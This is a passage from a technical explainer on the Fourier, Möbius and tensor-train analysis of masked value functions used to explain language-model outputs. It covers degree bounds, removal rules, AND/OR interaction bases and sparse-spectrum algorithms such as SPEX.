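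(s + t)x/2 + (s − t)y/2

The output is s · x if s equals t, and s · y otherwise. This function has four terms, each of size 1/2. Replacing x and y with two copies of the whole function, each with its own new inputs, gives a function of degree three. Each such replacement multiplies the number of terms by four and halves their size.

A ±1-valued function of degree d also has at most 4^(d−1) · 2^d Möbius terms, or 128 for degree three. By the Fourier-to-Möbius conversion, a set S can have a nonzero Möbius coefficient only if some set containing S has a nonzero Fourier coefficient. At most 4^(d−1) sets have nonzero Fourier coefficients, and each has at most 2^d subsets.

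### How many inputs can a low-degree label use?

Nisan and Szegedy proved in 1994 that a function with two possible outputs and degree d depends on at most d · 2^(d−1) inputs, however long the text is. O'Donnell's version of the proof uses the lemma that a function of degree at most k that isn't zero everywhere is non-zero on at least 1/2^k of the masks. This lemma also holds for real-valued functions.

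The lemma follows by induction on the number of inputs. Fixing one input as kept, and then as removed, gives two functions of the remaining inputs. If neither is zero everywhere, each is non-zero on at least 1/2^k of its masks, and so is the original. If one of them is zero everywhere, the original is m_i or 1 − m_i times a function of degree at most k − 1. That function is non-zero on at least 1/2^(k−1) of its masks, and multiplying by m_i or 1 − m_i halves this fraction, so the original is non-zero on at least 1/2^k of its masks.

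Switching input i changes the output by an amount that is a function of the other inputs and has degree at most d − 1, because the switch removes i from every term containing it. If the output depends on i, this change is non-zero on a fraction of at least 1/2^(d−1) of masks, so i has an influence of at least 1/2^(d−1).

The influences sum to at most d. For a ±1-valued function, the influence of input i is the sum of F(T)² over the sets T containing i. Adding this up over all inputs counts each F(T)² exactly |T| times, which is at most d times, and the squares sum to 1. If every relevant input has influence at least 1/2^(d−1), there are at most d · 2^(d−1) relevant inputs.

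The theorem also implies that a label depending on many inputs must have interactions among several of them. A yes-or-no answer of degree five can depend on at most 80 inputs, so an answer that depends on each of 100 sentences has degree at least six. If it depends on each of 1,000 words, its degree is at least eight.

Later work removed the factor d. Chiarelli and colleagues replaced the influence of an input with a weight of 2^(−d_i), where d_i is the size of the largest set containing input i that has a non-zero Möbius coefficient, and proved a bound of 6.614 · 2^d inputs. Their construction has 3 · 2^(d−1) − 2 inputs, so only the constant remains open. Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, extended the method to measures other than degree, and *On the number of relevant variables for discrete functions* (2024) uses a constant of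 4.394. These improvements matter only at high degree. For degree three, Nisan and Szegedy's 1994 bound is 12 inputs and the construction has 10, whereas 6.614 · 2^3 is about 53. The 1994 bound is smaller than 6.614 · 2^d up to degree 13.

Explanations sometimes replace a word with one of several alternatives instead of masking it, which gives each input more than two states. In *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, Valyuzhenich (2026) proved that if each input has q ≥ 3 states, a function of degree d with outputs 0 and 1 has at most a constant times q^d relevant variables. For three states, the bound is 8.25 · 3^d.

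A label's degree and its sensitivity to single changes also limit each other. The sensitivity of a function is the largest number of inputs, at any one mask, that would each change the output if switched alone. Huang proved in 2019 that the degree is at most the square of the sensitivity. So if no masked version of a text has more than three words that would each flip the label if switched alone, the label has degree at most nine.

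### Why this fails for real-valued outputs

Both theorems fail when the output can be any real number. A logit that adds up the effects of 500 words has degree one and depends on all 500. At degree one, the theorem for labels would allow only one input and one Fourier coefficient. The coefficients also don't have to be multiples of a fixed number, since each word can have any weight. Restricting the range of the output doesn't help, because the mean of the 500 single-word parities always lies between −1 and +1 and still has 500 terms.

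A real-valued function of degree d can have as many terms as there are sets of at most d inputs. For 100 inputs, that is 101 terms at degree one, 5,051 at degree two and 166,751 at degree three. For 1,000 inputs, it is already 500,501 at degree two. These numbers are far below 2^n, but low degree alone doesn't determine which of the terms are present.

Sparsity doesn't imply low degree either. The parity and the AND of all n inputs both have degree n, but parity is a single term in the Fourier basis and AND is a single term in the AND basis. So for a real-valued output, a researcher has to establish sparsity and low degree separately.

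### Exact and approximate sparsity

Many terms in an exact expansion contribute almost nothing to R². In the OR of three ANDs, for example, the size of a Fourier coefficient depends on how many of the three ANDs its variables come from.

| Groups touched | Number of coefficients | Size of each | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 49/512 | 87.0% |
| 2 | 147 | 7/512 | 12.4% |
| 3 | 343 | 1/512 | 0.6% |

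Two-thirds of the coefficients together account for less than one per cent of the variance. The function has degree nine, but its terms involving at most three sentences give an R² of 0.94.

The 21 largest coefficients and a suitable constant can also be written compactly in the Möbius basis as 0.04 + 0.77 · (A_1 + A_2 + A_3), with the same R² of 0.87. Whether the groups add up or substitute for one another matters little on random masks, because at least two groups are complete on only 22 of the 512 masks. It matters much more on the intact passage, where all three groups are complete and the surrogate returns 2.34 while the model returns 1.

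High-degree ANDs are even easier to lose because their variance is tiny. Suppose an output is the sum of 20 single words, each of weight 1, and the AND of ten other words, also of weight 1. Dropping the AND cuts the Fourier expansion from 1,044 terms to 21 and lowers R² by only 0.0002. A ten-way AND would need a weight of 16 to have as much variance as one word of weight 1, and the required weight doubles with every two inputs added.

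If the AND has even more inputs, a random sample of masks may never switch it on. A mask keeps 15 given inputs with probability 1/32,768, so 20,000 random masks switch on a 15-way AND 0.6 times on average, and more than half of samples that size never switch it on. When that happens, the data are identical to data from a model without the AND, so no algorithm can tell the two models apart from these masks, whatever the term's weight. A test set of random masks is also unlikely to reveal the omission. About three in four test sets of 10,000 masks contain no mask that keeps all 15 inputs. It takes about 98,000 random masks to have a 95 per cent chance of switching on the AND at least once.

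This near-invisibility comes from the choice of masks. If each mask keeps an input with probability 0.9, it keeps all 15 inputs about one time in five, or about 4,100 times in a sample of 20,000 masks. The ordinary parities are no longer orthogonal under such masks, so the Fourier basis has to change too. *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* (Heidari and Khardon, 2025) describes the adapted basis, which rescales each input by its mean and standard deviation. Under uniform masks, the absolute values of an AND's coefficients add up to exactly 1, however many inputs it has. In the adapted basis for a keeping probability of 0.9, the sum for a 15-way AND is (0.9 + 0.3)^15, or about 15.

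That sum of absolute values bounds how many terms are needed to approximate the function. Suppose it equals L. If we keep only the coefficients of size at least ε/L, we keep at most L²/ε of them, and the squares of the rest add up to at most ε. For a decision tree with s leaves and outputs between −1 and 1, L is at most s, since each leaf's indicator contributes at most 1. A lopsided tree with 20 questions in a row has 21 leaves and can have over a million Fourier terms. With ε = 0.05, we keep at most 8,820 of them.

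### Small formulas and circuits

Theorists have asked the same question about whole classes of functions. A DNF (disjunctive normal form) is an OR of ANDs, where the ANDs may also contain absent inputs. Its size is the number of ANDs, and its width is the number of inputs in the largest one. The OR over nine sentences is a DNF of size three and width three. Any function with outputs 0 and 1 can be written as a DNF, so the results concern small or narrow DNFs.

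We can first remove the wide ANDs from a DNF. If the DNF has s ANDs, a uniformly random mask satisfies any given AND of more than log₂(s/ε) inputs with probability below ε/s. As O'Donnell shows, deleting all such ANDs therefore changes the output on at most a fraction ε of masks. With 100 ANDs and ε = 0.01, we can delete every AND of 14 or more inputs.

The remaining DNF is narrow, meaning each AND has at most a small number w of inputs, and a lemma by Håstad connects such DNFs with decision trees. The lemma considers fixing most of the inputs at random, leaving each one free with a small probability δ. This makes most of the ANDs false, and if any AND becomes true, the output is settled. The probability that the resulting function needs a decision tree of depth k or more is at most (5δw)^k. A tree of depth below k has no nonzero Fourier coefficients on sets of size k or larger, so the original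 function must have little weight on very large sets. Otherwise, many inputs in those sets would remain free after the random fixing, and the resulting function would still have weight on sets of size k or larger.

A DNF of width w, with outputs ±1, has all but ε of its total squared Fourier weight on sets of size at most a constant times w · log(1/ε). O'Donnell also proves that, for a DNF of size polynomial in n and a fixed ε, n^O(log log n) sets are enough to hold all but ε of the weight. This is slightly more than polynomial, and Mansour conjectured that a polynomial number suffices.

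Linial, Mansour and Nisan showed in 1989 that low-degree concentration extends to circuits with any fixed number of alternating layers of ANDs and ORs. For a fixed number of layers, the required degree grows only as a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. Parity has all its Fourier weight on the full set of n inputs, so no small circuit of this kind can compute it once n is large.

The constants in these proofs are large. For width three and ε = 0.1, the argument through Håstad's lemma gives a degree of 450, and a simpler one based on influences gives 60. Håstad's lemma gives the lower degree when ε is small. At ε = 0.001, it gives 1,080 and the simpler argument gives 6,000. None of these bounds is useful for an input with nine sentences, because the degree can't exceed nine.

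The theorems also assume that the output has two values, that masks are uniformly random and that a small formula or circuit in the mask bits computes the output. A language model's logit can take more than two values. A trained model's architecture alone doesn't guarantee that a small formula or circuit exists, so evidence for sparsity in language models has to come from measurement. On the mask assumption, Heidari and Khardon note that Fourier methods for learning DNFs have largely been limited to distributions in which the inputs vary independently. They extend the methods to some tree-shaped patterns of dependence, but in their basis a function can have non-zero coefficients on inputs that don't affect it.

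Even where the assumptions hold, concentration can be trivial. The theorems bound the squared weight left over, whereas R² depends on that weight as a fraction of the variance. For example, an OR of 100 ANDs of 14 sentences each equals 1 on fewer than one per cent of masks, so with ε = 0.05 the constant term alone satisfies the theorem, even though its R² is 0.

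## Can a different removal rule or a mixed basis make the explanation shorter?

The value function, which we have taken as given so far, depends on the removal rule. Suppose a medical model g takes three bits, each set to 1 if the patient has a particular symptom, and we want to explain its output for a patient with all three symptoms. One rule sets every removed bit to a fixed baseline, such as 0. Another replaces the removed bits with random values and averages the outputs. For the same model and patient, the value function can have one Möbius term under the first rule and eight under the second.

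### How averaging exchanges the two bases

We write the model as a sum of parities of the data bits x:

g(x) = Σ over all T of ĝ(T) · χ_T(x)

Here χ_T(x) is the same parity as before, applied to data bits instead of mask bits. The coefficients ĝ(T) describe the model and its data, and F(T) describes a value function and its masks.

Let the removal rule draw each removed bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. If the mask S keeps every bit in T, χ_T(x) stays as it is. If S removes any bit in T, that bit reverses the sign half of the time, so the parity averages to zero. The value function for the patient x is therefore

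f_x(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of ĝ(T) · χ_T(x)

This has the form of a Möbius expansion, and every function has only one such expansion, so a(T) = ĝ(T) · χ_T(x). The Möbius coefficients of the value function are therefore the model's Fourier coefficients, up to sign.

The result is a case of functional ANOVA, which splits a function of random variables into a constant, effects of single variables and joint effects. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) states the general version, which is that if the inputs are independent, the components are the Möbius transform of the conditional expectations, and for a fixed x they are the Harsanyi dividends of the corresponding value function.

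For the patient with all three symptoms, the two rules give these Möbius coefficients:

| Model | Removed bits | Empty set | Each single | Each pair | Triple | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | averaged | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 8 |
| XOR | set to 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 7 |
| XOR | averaged | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| OR | set to 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
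| OR | averaged | 7/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 8 |

AND has a short list of terms under a fixed baseline, XOR has one under averaging, and OR has a long list under both. Averaging shortens XOR's list but expands its Fourier spectrum over masks from two terms to eight, because the averaged value function is 1/2 plus half the AND of the three mask bits. With ten inputs, the averaged output differs from 1/2 on only one mask in 1,024, so the two-term list is hard to discover from random masks.

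Both rules are cases of a single formula. If each removed bit equals 1 with probability p, independently of the others, we can average over the removed bits by replacing each one with p in the AND expansion of g. This works because no bit occurs twice in a product. Each factor of the AND becomes p + (1 − p)m_i, which has both a constant and an m_i term unless p is 0 or 1. Each factor of the parity becomes (1 − 2p) − 2(1 − p)m_i, whose constant term is zero only when p = 1/2. At p = 0.4, the XOR has eight terms again: 0.496 for the constant, 0.024 for each single input, −0.144 for each pair and 0.864 for the triple.

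*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states that a product of two variables is a pure interaction only if they are uncorrelated and have mean zero; otherwise the single variables explain part of it. Under uniform draws, a parity meets this condition because its factors have mean zero, but an AND does not because its factors have mean 1/2. Similarly, with a fixed baseline, a pure product has single-variable effects when the baseline is not zero. In a model containing the term β₁₂x₁x₂, the formulas in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) give the first variable an effect of (β₁ + β₁₂b₂)(x₁ − b₁), where b is the baseline.

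The factor x₁ − b₁ also means that an input equal to its baseline has no effect. Suppose a model computes the OR of three symptoms and a patient has none of them. With a baseline of 0, every masked output is 0, so the Möbius list is empty. With a baseline of 1, the output is 1 on every mask except the full one, so the list has two terms, a constant of 1 and −1 for the triple. The empty list is shorter, but it doesn't show that the model returns 0 because all three symptoms are absent.

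Correlated replacements also add terms. Suppose the rule draws each removed bit uniformly but always gives the first two symptoms the same value when it removes both. Their parity is then always +1 instead of averaging to zero. For the patient with all three symptoms, the averaged XOR has five terms instead of two, including 1/2 for the third symptom alone. Words in a sentence are far from independent, so terms in the two bases don't match one to one under a rule that samples plausible text.

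Changing the basis leaves every masked output the same, but changing the removal rule can change all of them except the output on the intact input. The one-term list for the AND and its eight-term list are both exact, with R² = 1, but they describe different value functions. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* makes this point about averaging, where the background distribution defines what one is estimating. Choosing a rule because its list is short is therefore a mistake. The choice should depend on whether the question is how the model responds to blanks or how it responds on average when part of the input is unknown.

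Averaging also multiplies the number of model runs. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used 100 background samples for every mask in its experiments on tabular data. With 20 inputs, explaining one output this way takes about 105 million runs.

### A basis for substitutes

Even with the removal rule fixed, one can look for a basis that suits the function. In *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases*, Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues (2020) study a basis whose terms are ANDs of removed inputs. They show that a function can be sparse in either this basis or the parity basis without being sparse in the other. An OR needs two terms in the AND basis.

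Their main example is a preference function, which contains the maximum over the items a customer has. A language model might behave like this if only the strongest piece of evidence counted. Suppose three sentences support an answer with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the output is the largest strength among those kept. The Möbius basis needs all seven non-empty sets, with coefficients 3, 2, 1, −2, −1, −1 and 1. ORs give a shorter sum:

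f = m₁ + OR(1,2) + OR(1,2,3)

The third sentence alone switches on one term, the second alone switches on two, and the first alone switches on all three. With n different strengths, n ORs are enough, while the Möbius list has 2^n − 1 terms. Wendler and colleagues show that such functions are also dense in the parity basis.

They tested the idea on real tasks. A function for placing facilities in a water network was sparse in their basis but dense in the parity basis. Their basis also needed about half as many coefficients for bidders' valuations in combinatorial auctions. In both cases, the sites or goods can substitute for one another, which ORs represent well. Whether the same holds for a passage of text depends on how repetitive the passage is.

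### Splitting an output between ANDs and ORs

An output may contain both AND and OR effects. If it is the AND of ten sentences plus the OR of ten others, the AND basis needs 1,024 terms, because it takes 1,023 to express the OR. The OR basis also needs 1,024, because it takes 1,023 to express the AND. A basis that includes both kinds of term needs only two. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses such mixed lists to explain neural networks. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) describes the procedure, which has four steps in the notation used here.

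1. Run the model on all 2^n masks.
2. Choose a number γ(S) for each mask and split the output into f_and(S) = f(S)/2 + γ(S) and f_or(S) = f(S)/2 − γ(S).
3. Take the Möbius coefficients of f_and as the AND terms. For the OR terms, exchange kept and removed inputs in f_or, take the Möbius coefficients and reverse their signs, as in the OR formula given earlier.
4. Adjust the numbers γ(S) until the absolute values of all AND and OR coefficients on non-empty sets add up to as little as possible.

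The fourth step minimises the sum of absolute values in place of the number of terms, as LASSO regression does, because this sum is much easier to minimise and minimising it usually makes many coefficients zero. In the example with 20 sentences, the best choice is half the AND minus half the OR. The first part is then exactly the AND and the second exactly the OR, and the penalty is 2.

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, one AND term adds 0.87 to a model's log-odds for the next word "variation" when "strong" and "spatial" are both present. One OR term lowers the log-odds for "rules" by 0.53 when at least one of "fly" and "airspace" is present.

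The two lists together always reproduce the model's output on every mask. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) proves that f_and contains only AND terms and f_or only OR terms, apart from a constant for the fully masked input. The two parts add up to f for any choice of γ, even a random one, so a perfect match on all 2^n masks is not evidence that the chosen split is the right one.

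In practice, the match is approximate. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) reports that small noise in the outputs can strongly affect the coefficients of large sets, so its experiments first learn a noise term and subtract it. It uses ANDs and ORs to show that large sets have almost no effect, but only ANDs to count the salient terms. Counts from different papers are comparable only if the papers handle noise in the same way and allow the same kinds of terms.

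### Several equally short lists

For a fixed split, the AND and OR coefficients are unique. The split itself need not be, even at the minimum of the penalty. The smallest example has two inputs that simply add up:

m₁ + m₂ = AND(1,2) + OR(1,2)

Both sides have two terms and a penalty of 2. The inputs do not interact in the left side's terms, but in the right side's terms they act only jointly, once as complements and once as substitutes.

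Ties of this kind are common because every AND and every OR equals 1 on the full mask, so the coefficients must add up to f([n]) − f(∅), the difference between the outputs with everything kept and everything removed. If that difference is positive, all exact lists without negative coefficients have the same penalty, however many terms they contain. For example, 2m₁ + m₂ and m₁ + AND(1,2) + OR(1,2) are the same function and both have a penalty of 3, but the first has two terms and the second has three.

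For the XOR of three inputs under a fixed baseline, a mixed list is shorter than the seven Möbius terms, but there are at least three ways to write it:

XOR = OR(1,2,3) − AND(1,2) − AND(1,3) − AND(2,3) + 3 · AND(1,2,3)

XOR = 3 · OR(1,2,3) − OR(1,2) − OR(1,3) − OR(2,3) + AND(1,2,3)

XOR = 2 · OR(1,2,3) + 2 · AND(1,2,3) − m₁ − m₂ − m₃

Each has five terms and a penalty of 7, and no split has a smaller penalty. Suppose we weight each mask that keeps one input by 2, each that keeps two by −2 and the full mask by 1, then add up the weighted outputs. The total is 7 for the XOR and either 1 or −1 for every AND and OR, so the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to at least 7. A reader would conclude from the first list that paired inputs act jointly, from the second that they substitute for each other, and from the third that pairs don't matter.

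*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that its mixed lists are sparser than plain Möbius lists and carry over better between networks. Since the mixed method produces 2 · 2^n coefficients, the comparison counts each plain coefficient twice. This evens out the number of coefficients, but the mixed method still has more freedom to tune them. Setting γ = f/2 puts everything into the AND part, so the mixed method's minimum penalty can't exceed that of the plain list. A smaller penalty on its own therefore doesn't show that the network computes ORs. Better transfer between networks is stronger evidence, because the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

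Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concept?*, acknowledge that there is no solid guarantee that interactions represent meaningful concepts, and run four kinds of empirical test. Such tests can support the claim that interactions recur across inputs or networks. But we can't use tests on the masks of a single input to choose between tied lists, because those lists agree on every mask.

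The group also replied with a proof, in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024), that interactions are sparse under three conditions: the high-order derivatives of the output are zero, confidence never falls as the mask hides less, and confidence doesn't fall much on masked inputs. The second condition depends on the removal rule. For the three-way XOR with a baseline of 0, the output is 0, 1, 0 and 1 as the number of kept inputs rises from zero to three, which violates the condition. With averaging, the output is 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which satisfies it.

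*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) extends the sparsity result to ORs, arguing that they are ANDs under reversed masking. The algebra supports that step, but the conditions need checking again because swapping kept and removed inputs makes a network's confidence fall with the size of the set if it previously rose.

### Tensor trains

All the bases so far change one input at a time, and so do the removal rules when replacements are independent. This suggests measuring a property that such changes leave alone. We can arrange the 2^n outputs in an n-dimensional table with two positions, removed and kept, along each side. Mathematicians call such a table a tensor. The simplest tensors are products with one bracket for each input:

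f(S) = (α₁ + β₁m₁)(α₂ + β₂m₂) … (α_n + β_nm_n)

The CP rank of f is the smallest number of such products that add up to f. An AND is the single product Π m_i, and a parity is the single product Π(1 − 2m_i), so both have rank 1. An OR is 1 − Π(1 − m_i), and an XOR is 1/2 − (1/2) · Π(1 − 2m_i), so each has rank at most 2.

The Möbius transform keeps the "removed" entry of each input and replaces the "kept" entry with the difference between the two. The Fourier transform replaces the two entries with half their sum and half their difference. Both steps are reversible, so neither transform changes the rank. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, prove that the table of outputs and the table of Möbius coefficients have the same rank. Kim and Lee describe the Möbius transform as an operator of rank 1. When 40 per cent of the replacement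 values are ones, the XOR has eight Möbius terms but is still a constant plus one product.

A tensor train is a more flexible form of the same idea. It has two small matrices for each input, one for "removed" and one for "kept". To compute f(S), one picks the matrix for each input that matches the mask and multiplies them in order. The rank of the train is the largest number of quantities that must be carried from one input to the next. An OR needs two, the constant 1 and a marker that stays at 1 until the mask keeps an input. A sum of 500 word effects also needs two, the constant and the running total, whereas its CP rank is 500 if all the effects are positive.

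| Function | Möbius terms | Fourier terms | Train rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 10 inputs | 1 | 1,024 | 1 |
| XOR of 10 inputs | 1,023 | 2 | 2 |
| OR of 10 inputs | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Sum of 500 inputs | 500 | 501 | 2 |
| OR of ten ANDs of 3 separate inputs each | 1,023 | 1,073,741,824 | 3 |
| Any function of the number of kept inputs out of 20 | up to 1,048,576 | up to 1,048,576 | at most 11 |

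The last row includes the probability computed from a logit with 20 equal effects, which a train stores in fewer than 5,000 numbers.

The ranks in the table assume a suitable order of the inputs. Suppose an answer requires ten facts and the passage states each of them in two different sentences. If the two sentences for each fact are neighbours in the train, the rank is 2, because any point in the train separates the sentences of at most one fact. If all ten first statements precede all ten second ones, the train must keep track at its midpoint of which of the ten facts are still missing. The rank there is 2^10 = 1,024, by a theorem of Heidari and colleagues. Finding a good order may require knowing which sentences state the same fact, which is part of what the explanation should reveal.

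### Two tests of tensor methods

The two tensor papers use low rank for different purposes. Kim and Lee use it to speed up the Faithful Shapley Interaction index, which is based on the best-fitting surrogate with terms up to a chosen size, under particular weights. They show that the computation that turns model outputs into scores has a low-rank form, whatever the outputs are. They tested their method on six tabular datasets with 8 to 20 inputs and four types of model. With terms of up to three inputs, it took 25 milliseconds on a dataset with 14 inputs, compared with 2 seconds for the existing software SHAP-IQ and 7 seconds for a direct calculation. With 20 inputs it took 8 seconds, while SHAP-IQ ran out of memory and the direct calculation took more than an hour.

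The results agreed with the direct calculation to within rounding error. Part of the advantage over SHAP-IQ comes from that software's implementation, which stores a mostly empty 2^n × 2^n matrix. The timings begin after the model has produced all 2^n outputs, so the method speeds up the summary but doesn't reduce the number of queries. Kim and Lee put the method's limit at about 25 inputs.

Heidari and colleagues assume instead that the outputs themselves have low rank, so they can estimate the whole table from a small part of it. Their inputs are groups of training data, and each query requires training a model on the chosen groups. In the main test, small transformers learned to chain arithmetic relations from 24 groups, several of which taught the same relation. The tensor train, fitted to 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets, predicted unseen outcomes with a normalised squared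 error of 0.071, compared with 0.669 for a sum of single effects, 0.342 for a surrogate with terms of up to three groups and 0.257 for the best method without tensors. Both tensor models had lower errors with 512 subsets than every method without tensors had with 1,024.

That task favoured the tensor models because its redundant and complementary groups give a function high degree and low rank. The gains were smaller on other tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on subsets of facts about sport and music, R² on unseen subsets was 0.58 for single effects and 0.67 for one tensor model, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.08 across data splits. For a news classifier, a tensor train narrowly had the smallest errors in Shapley values at 128 observations (0.329 against 0.356 for single effects), but the simpler methods did better across other observation budgets.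 None of these experiments masks words in a prompt, so they don't establish that a language model's output has low rank as a function of the prompt's words.

### What a low-rank form leaves unreadable

A product of brackets can sometimes be easier to read than a list. Heidari and colleagues mention m₁ + m₁m₂ = m₁(1 + m₂), where the first input counts once on its own and twice when the second is present. Larger tensor trains are rarely this easy to read. Multiplying every matrix for one input by an invertible matrix on the right, and every matrix for the next input by that matrix's inverse on the left, leaves every output unchanged. Two trains with completely different numbers can therefore represent the same function, so the individual entries have no fixed meaning.

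A train makes it quick to compute any single coefficient. To compute a(T), we multiply one matrix per input in order, using the "kept" matrix minus the "removed" matrix for each input in T and the "removed" matrix for every other input. F(T) is computed the same way, with half the difference of the two matrices for each input in T and half their sum for the others. With 20 inputs and a small rank, either calculation is almost instant. But writing out the whole explanation still requires choosing a basis, and in the Möbius basis an OR of ten inputs still has 1,023 terms.

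## How can a sparse Fourier spectrum be found without trying every mask?

Computing a Fourier coefficient from its definition requires running the model on all 2^n masks, which is too many for a long text. Another method is to run the model on only a sample of masks and fit the coefficients by LASSO regression, whose penalty sets most of them to zero. But the regression needs a column for every set of inputs that might have a nonzero coefficient, and the number of sets of up to d inputs grows like n^d. With sets of up to five inputs, a text of 100 words needs 79 million columns and a text of 1,000 words needs about 8 trillion.

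The number of model runs needed is a separate question from the amount of searching. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats identifying a few influential features from masked queries as a problem in information theory, without assuming any particular algorithm. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggests that the number of runs must grow with the number of non-zero terms, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Butler and colleagues use this as a rough guide. For 100 terms among 79 million candidates, 100 times the base-2 logarithm of 79 million is about 2,600 runs, ignoring constant factors. That many runs is often feasible, and the difficulty is finding the right terms without listing every candidate.

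Kang and colleagues consider the direct regression feasible when n and d are small enough to list every column. They observe that fitting parities this way typically gives a higher R² than fitting ANDs.

### Earlier search algorithms

Goldreich and Levin (1989) found an algorithm that searches the spectrum by repeatedly splitting it. The algorithm first separates the coefficients of sets that contain input 1 from those of sets that don't. It estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each part, discards any part whose sum is too small, and splits the rest by whether the sets contain input 2, then input 3 and so on. If the mean square of the function is 1 and we want every coefficient of size at least 0.1, then by Parseval's identity at most 100 parts have a large enough sum to keep at any stage. Kushilevitz and Mansour (1991) used this kind of search to learn decision trees. The search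 is efficient in theory, but each stage needs on the order of 10,000 pairs of runs to estimate the sums accurately enough, or about two million runs in total for 100 inputs. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) uses ideas from error-correcting codes instead. For s non-zero terms in random positions, its algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to s · n, even with noisy outputs. Signal-processing researchers call this problem the sparse Walsh–Hadamard transform, after another name for the Fourier expansion on bits.

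Kang and colleagues adapted SPRIGHT to language models to create SPEX (Spectral Explainer). They report that the original SPRIGHT algorithm failed on every problem they considered.

### A miniature with four inputs

Suppose a value function on four inputs has only two non-zero coefficients, F({1,3}) = 3 and F({2,3}) = −2, and we want to find them from the outputs. We start with the four masks that remove inputs 3 and 4. These are ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,2}, and their outputs are 1, −5, 5 and −1. We then take the Fourier transform of these outputs over inputs 1 and 2 only, which gives four numbers that we can think of as buckets.

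| Masks | Outputs | Bucket ∅ | Bucket {1} | Bucket {2} | Bucket {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inputs 3 and 4 removed | 1, −5, 5, −1 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| the same with input 3 kept | −1, 5, −5, 1 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| the same with input 4 kept | 1, −5, 5, −1 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

While inputs 3 and 4 are absent, the parities of {1}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {1,3,4} are identical, so the bucket for {1} contains the sum of their four coefficients. This effect, called aliasing, sorts 16 coefficients into four buckets with only four runs. Because the spectrum is sparse, each of the two non-zero terms is the only one in its bucket.

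To find which of the four possible sets has coefficient 3, we repeat the runs with input 3 kept. This switches the sign of every term whose set contains input 3. Both non-zero buckets change sign, so both terms contain input 3. Keeping input 4 instead changes nothing, so neither term contains input 4. The terms must be {1,3} with coefficient 3 and {2,3} with coefficient −2.

This took 12 of the 16 possible masks, a small saving. But with 20 inputs, the same procedure takes 4 · 19 = 76 runs out of about a million, if the two terms again land in separate buckets.

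Terms can also collide. If we vary inputs 3 and 4 and remove inputs 1 and 2, both terms fall into the bucket for {3}, which contains 3 − 2 = 1. Keeping input 1 changes this bucket to −3 − 2 = −5. A shift can change the sign of a lone term but not its size, so the change from 1 to −5 shows that the bucket holds more than one term. Once we know both terms from the other group of masks, we can subtract them from this bucket, which leaves 0.

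When there are more terms, subtracting one that has been found can reveal another. Li and colleagues give an example with non-zero coefficients on {2}, {2,3}, {1,3} and {1,2,3,4}, using the same two groups of masks. The term {2,3} is never alone, because it shares its bucket with {1,3} in one group and with {2} in the other. But {1,3} is alone in one of the groups, so the algorithm can find it there, subtract it from the bucket it shares with {2,3}, and then identify {2,3}.

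### How SPEX handles a thousand inputs

Varying a few chosen inputs and removing the rest works badly for text. If we vary eight words out of 100, the single-word terms for the other 92 all fall into the bucket for ∅. Li and colleagues avoid such collisions by assuming that the non-zero terms are placed at random among all subsets of the inputs. That assumption doesn't suit language models, because a random subset of 100 words has about 50 members, while the terms with large coefficients tend to involve only a few words.

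SPEX therefore draws b random sets of inputs and combines them in every possible way to form 2^b masks. Each mask keeps the inputs that belong to an odd number of the sets in its combination. The Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs again gives 2^b buckets, but a term's bucket now depends on whether its set T shares an odd or an even number of inputs with each of the b random sets. Any two terms land in the same bucket with probability 1/2^b, even if both are single words.

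Kang and colleagues use b = 8, which gives 256 buckets, and repeat the construction with C = 3 independent groups. For a text of 100 words, each bucket adds up 2^92 coefficients. If 100 coefficients are large, then in each group about 68 per cent of them have no other large coefficient in their bucket. About 97 per cent are separated from the other large coefficients in this way in at least one of the three groups.

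We could identify a lone term by shifting the masks by one input at a time, as in the miniature, but 1,000 words would take 1,000 shifts. SPEX instead switches many inputs at once. A shift by a set P changes the term's sign if T and P have an odd number of inputs in common, so each shift gives the answer to one yes-or-no question about T. There are about 8 trillion sets of up to five inputs among 1,000, slightly fewer than 2^43, so 43 well-chosen questions could in principle distinguish them all, though SPEX uses 55.

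The extra questions help because some answers may be wrong. Besides its large term, each bucket contains a vast number of small ones, and their total can outweigh the large term after some shifts. SPEX therefore takes its shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code developed for digital communication.

Each set T corresponds to a string of n bits that represents T, followed by the p correct answers. The code ensures that the strings for any two sets differ in at least 2t + 1 places, for a t that we choose. The decoder receives n zeros followed by the observed answers. This input differs from the correct string in |T| of the first n places, plus one place for each wrong answer. If the total is at most t, the correct string is the closest valid one, and a standard algorithm (Berlekamp–Massey) finds it efficiently.

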